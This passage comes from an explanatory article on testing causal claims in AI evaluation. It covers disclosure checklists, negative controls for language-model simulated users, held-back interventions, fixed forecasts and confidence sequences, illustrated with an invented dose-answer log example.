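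The coders also disagreed a lot. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. It was 0.56 for the type of claim, 0.52 for tests that could refute an assumption, 0.43 for using scores as causal support and 0.26 for disclosing assumptions. Depending on how Lin and Liu resolved the disagreements, 19 or 26 of the 30 papers used a score in place of assumptions. They argue that the low agreement on disclosure shows how unclear the papers are, which may be right, but an unclear coding rule would produce the same disagreement. They also acknowledge that the results can't show how common the problem is across the field, because they chose the ten papers deliberately instead of at random.

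Joshi and colleagues report a related pilot study of 186 claims in 50 papers. They found that 53.5% of the claims used wording that could imply more than the method supports, such as "encodes" for something that a classifier can only detect. A language model assigned these labels, with some human checking. When seven models repeated the task with fixed instructions, their figures ranged from 34% to 66%, so the share depends heavily on the labeller. Joshi and colleagues also stress that loose wording doesn't make the underlying results unreliable.

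### A rule for disclosing assumptions

Lin and Liu want conferences to add five requirements to their submission checklists:

1. State in the abstract whether the paper makes a causal claim or only reports an association.
2. If the claim is causal, name the strategy that identifies it.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons and evidence for each.
4. For each core assumption, give a test that could refute it, an analysis of how the results change if it fails, or a statement of what finding would count against it.
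5. Discuss how the conclusions change if the key assumptions fail.

The idea comes from economics, where researchers routinely state the assumptions their causal claims depend on. It would suit log analysis equally well. The dose analyst would have to write that topic is the only thing they needed to adjust for, and a reviewer could then ask whether clinical details such as the patient's weight also matter.

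One objection to the rule is that researchers will paste in standard paragraphs without improving their evidence. Lin and Liu accept this risk and reply that guidance for reviewers should distinguish real assumptions and tests from empty ones. This only partly answers the objection, because a researcher can satisfy the fourth requirement with a statement alone and run no new test. The rule still seems worth having, because it takes little effort to follow and a reviewer can't challenge an assumption that nobody has written down. But the evidence for a causal claim has to come from checks that could prove the analyst wrong.

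### Negative controls

A negative control is a comparison that should show no effect if the analysis is sound. *The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) used negative controls to study simulated users, language models that play people in experiments. Researchers give a simulated user a description, such as "a 30-year-old man", and compare its reactions to two versions of a product. This looks like a perfectly controlled trial because the same user sees both versions.

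A language model simulating a user fills in whatever the description leaves out, drawing on the rest of the conversation. If one health assistant talks about exercise in technical terms, the simulated man may become a serious athlete, while he remains less active with the other assistant. The experiment then compares different people as well as different assistants.

To detect this drift, the researchers asked about traits that the experiment couldn't change in a real person, such as race and citizenship. They tested six models in three settings: a survey with a leading statement about immigration, and conversations in which an assistant discussed either a book or a film favourably or unfavourably. They measured drift by the total variation distance, which is 0 if the answers have the same distribution in both conditions and 1 if they don't overlap at all:

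```
distance  =  ½ × sum over answers z of  | P(z | condition 1) − P(z | condition 0) |
```

The distances were substantial for most models, although two models drifted very little in the film conversations. Most experiments ran each simulated user 30 times per condition. With that many runs, chance alone produces an average distance of about 0.10 on a yes-or-no question that a user answers each way half the time, so an analyst should compare the result with that figure instead of zero.

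Adding the same details to the user's description in both conditions often reduced the drift. In the survey, though, adding region, income, education and marital status at first increased the drift for several models, while adding religion and answers to questions about the survey's subject tended to reduce it. The estimated effects also changed as the researchers added details, then levelled off. This suggests that drift had distorted the original estimates, but it doesn't show that the added details removed all the bias.

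A good control must be something the intervention can't affect, and it must depend on the hidden traits that cause the bias. These requirements can conflict. Race meets the first but may reveal little about a change in someone's taste in books. Some of the survey's controls were questions about how much priority the government should give to problems such as terrorism, and a statement about border security could plausibly change a real person's answer.

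The dose company could use as a control the users who stated a credential last month but not in today's conversation. If memory is off, the network never receives last month's statement, so it can't affect today's answer. Suppose these users asked 100 of the 800 dangerous questions without a credential. If only topic matters, their dose rate should be about 30%, like everyone else's. But if clinical details drive the answers and these users include them three quarters of the time, as other clinicians do, their rate will be 50%, compared with 27% for the other 700 questions. That 23-point gap would show that the topic-only explanation is missing a variable.

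This control would miss some problems. Suppose topic is all that matters and the filter deletes 80% of dose answers from everyone. The logged rate then falls equally for last month's clinicians and other users, so the control shows no difference even though the filter distorts the estimated effect of a credential.

*Negative controls*, a paper on the limitations of the method, warns that a negative control can fail because selection or measurement error, rather than confounding, produced a false association, and that it can pass because two opposite biases cancelled. *Negative controls and how to use them* therefore recommends deciding beforehand which bias the control should detect and in which direction.

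### Interventions held back from the analysis

Another check is to withhold some interventions from the analyst, ask for predictions of their effects, and compare the predictions with the results. *Searching for What Matters* (2026) does this with simulated data. Its methods propose causal hypotheses from observations alone, and an evaluator tests them by intervening on a causal model that the methods had no access to. *Causal network models of SARS-CoV-2 expression and aging* did something similar with real cells, scoring methods for finding gene networks on how well they predicted the effects of 41 measured interventions.

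The strength of a test depends on what the company holds back from the analyst. If the analyst has already seen what happens when an engineer deletes credentials, testing the same edit on new conversations shows only whether the effect extends to those conversations. A new kind of edit, or a new combination of edits, is a better test of the causal structure. As *Outcome-Aware Agents* (2026) explains, a structural model gives each variable its own mechanism, so an analyst should be able to learn the mechanisms separately and combine them.

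Suppose the dose company has an output filter that replaces 80% of dose answers to dangerous questions with a stock message. The analyst knows from replay that removing the credential lowers the network's dose rate from 50% to 30%. If the company removes the credential and also loosens the filter so that it replaces only 40% of doses, the share of users who receive a dose should be:

```
30% written by the network  ×  60% passed by the filter  =  18%
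```

If the real figure is 28%, the analyst was wrong to assume that the network and the filter work separately. Perhaps the filter also reads the user's message and is stricter when the message contains a credential. A correct prediction would support the model for this combination, but not for every possible change. *Algorithmic Approaches to Sequential Decision-Making and Social Epistemology* (2026) makes this point using the work of the philosopher James Woodward, who argued that a causal relationship may hold under some interventions and fail under others.

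### Forecasts fixed before the outcome

An analyst who already knows the outcome can adjust a model until it fits, often without meaning to. Committing to a forecast first prevents this, so Williams and colleagues froze their predictions for GPT-5.4 before inspecting the results.

A forecast is a weak test of a causal claim if nothing will change. The credential and vocabulary rules both predict that next month's log will look like this month's, so a correct forecast wouldn't favour either. The analyst should forecast the result of a planned change. Suppose that next month the company will receive 600 dangerous questions with a credential and remove the credential from a random half. The credential rule predicts doses for 50% of the unedited questions and 30% of the edited ones, while the vocabulary rule predicts 50% for both.

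With 300 questions in each half, the difference has a standard error of about 4 points. If the credential rule is right, the measured drop should almost always be between 12 and 28 points, and a drop of 3 would be strong evidence against it. The analyst should also record in advance which model version the forecast covers and how to count blank answers. If the company changes the system prompt that month, the comparison is still fair because both halves get the new prompt, but the result may not apply to the service under the old prompt.

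### Error bounds when testing stops early

A reviewer should also ask how the analyst decided when to stop testing. An ordinary 95% confidence interval assumes a sample size chosen in advance. If the true effect is zero and an analyst checks the results up to ten times at even intervals, stopping at the first significant result, the chance of a false positive is about 19% instead of 5%.

Asiaee offers a solution called a confidence sequence. It gives an interval after every test, with at least a 95% chance that all the intervals contain the true value, so the analyst can stop whenever they like. The simple version divides the permitted 5% error among all possible sample sizes, giving less to larger ones:

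```
error allowed at test n     =  e(n)  =  6 × 0.05 / (π² × n²)
half-width after n tests    =  square root of [ ln(2 / e(n)) / (2n) ]
```

The error probabilities allowed at each n add up to 5%. After 100 tests, the interval extends about 26 percentage points either side of the estimate, compared with 14 for the same kind of bound when the sample size is fixed in advance.

A more efficient version imagines, for each possible value of the true average, a gambler who starts with $1 and bets against that value on every test. If the value is correct and the bets are fair, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. The analyst rejects any value for which the gambler reaches $20.

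These guarantees hold only if every score lies between 0 and 1 and the inputs are drawn independently from a stated distribution. An analyst who steers testing towards likely failures must also weight the results and set each test's selection probabilities before seeing its score.

Asiaee tested a group of 13 components that GPT-2 Small uses to identify which person a sentence refers to. Restoring these components after disrupting the model's input recovered about 97% of its normal behaviour. The betting method needed 102 tests to establish that the true figure was at least 90%, while the simple method needed 1,875. In a separate simulation with 500 runs, the analyst checked the interval after every ten tests and stopped as soon as it excluded a chosen value. The 95% betting intervals still contained the true value in 96.6% of runs.

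Using earlier failures to steer the tests helped less. Random testing needed a median of 88 tests over five runs to show that a poor explanation's accuracy was below 70%, while steered testing needed 118. To confirm that a better explanation scored at least 90%, random testing needed a median of 1,217 tests and steered testing needed 3,800. These results give little reason to steer the tests, even though the method makes steering statistically safe.

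Each guarantee also covers only one quantity chosen in advance. An analyst who tries 20 explanations and reports the best one should divide the 5% error rate by 20, allowing each explanation 0.25%. If the inputs come from a filtered log, the interval describes only that log.

The control with random weights can also give a p-value for an internal explanation. If an analyst repeats the whole search on 20 randomised copies of the network and the real network scores higher than all of them, the p-value is 1/21, or just under 0.05.

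### A model report

A good report should fit on a page and show the reviewer what the conclusion depends on. In their checklist, Joshi and colleagues ask researchers to list the alternatives they haven't ruled out and the limits of their claim, which reports often omit. The example below uses the log from which a filter deleted dose answers. Its check results are invented, like the rest of the dose example.

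| Item | Report |
|---|---|
| Question | How much would the share of raw outputs containing a dose differ if every first message stated a clinical credential, compared with if none did? |
| Population | 10,000 conversations with one model version and memory off. The result doesn't cover other versions. |
| Graph | The user's job affects the credential and the topic. Both of these affect the dose. The topic and the dose affect entry into the log. |
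| Filter | It deletes 80% of conversations in which the assistant answers a dangerous question with a dose, at the same rate with and without a credential. It removed 592 conversations. |
| Assumptions | Within a topic, messages with and without a credential don't differ in anything else that affects the dose. Every deleted answer contained a dose. The labels for credential, topic and dose are accurate. |
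| Estimate | +3.6 points (95% interval from sampling error: 1.8 to 5.4). The effect is +20 points for dangerous questions and zero for ordinary ones. |
| Bounds for deleted answers | −3.6 to +7.9 points with no knowledge of their content. About 3.2 to 3.9 after reviewers found a dose in all 50 deleted answers sampled from each group. These ranges exclude sampling error. |
| Replay | Removing the credential from 400 dangerous questions lowered the dose rate from 50% to 30%. |
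| Negative control | Users who had stated a credential only last month got a dose for 31 of 100 dangerous questions, compared with 209 of 700 for other users who stated none. Deleted answers count as doses. The difference is 1 point (95% interval: −9 to 11). |
| Held-back intervention | A colleague added "I'm a nurse" to 200 dangerous questions without a credential. The analyst predicted a dose rate of 50%, and the result was 49%. |
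| Not ruled out | The network may respond to a confident tone instead of the job itself. Nobody has tested "I'm a shop manager". |
| Fixed forecast | Next month, removing the credential from a random 300 of 600 dangerous questions in the live service will lower their dose rate by 20 points compared with the other 300. |
| What would overturn the finding | A drop of less than 12 points in that test. |
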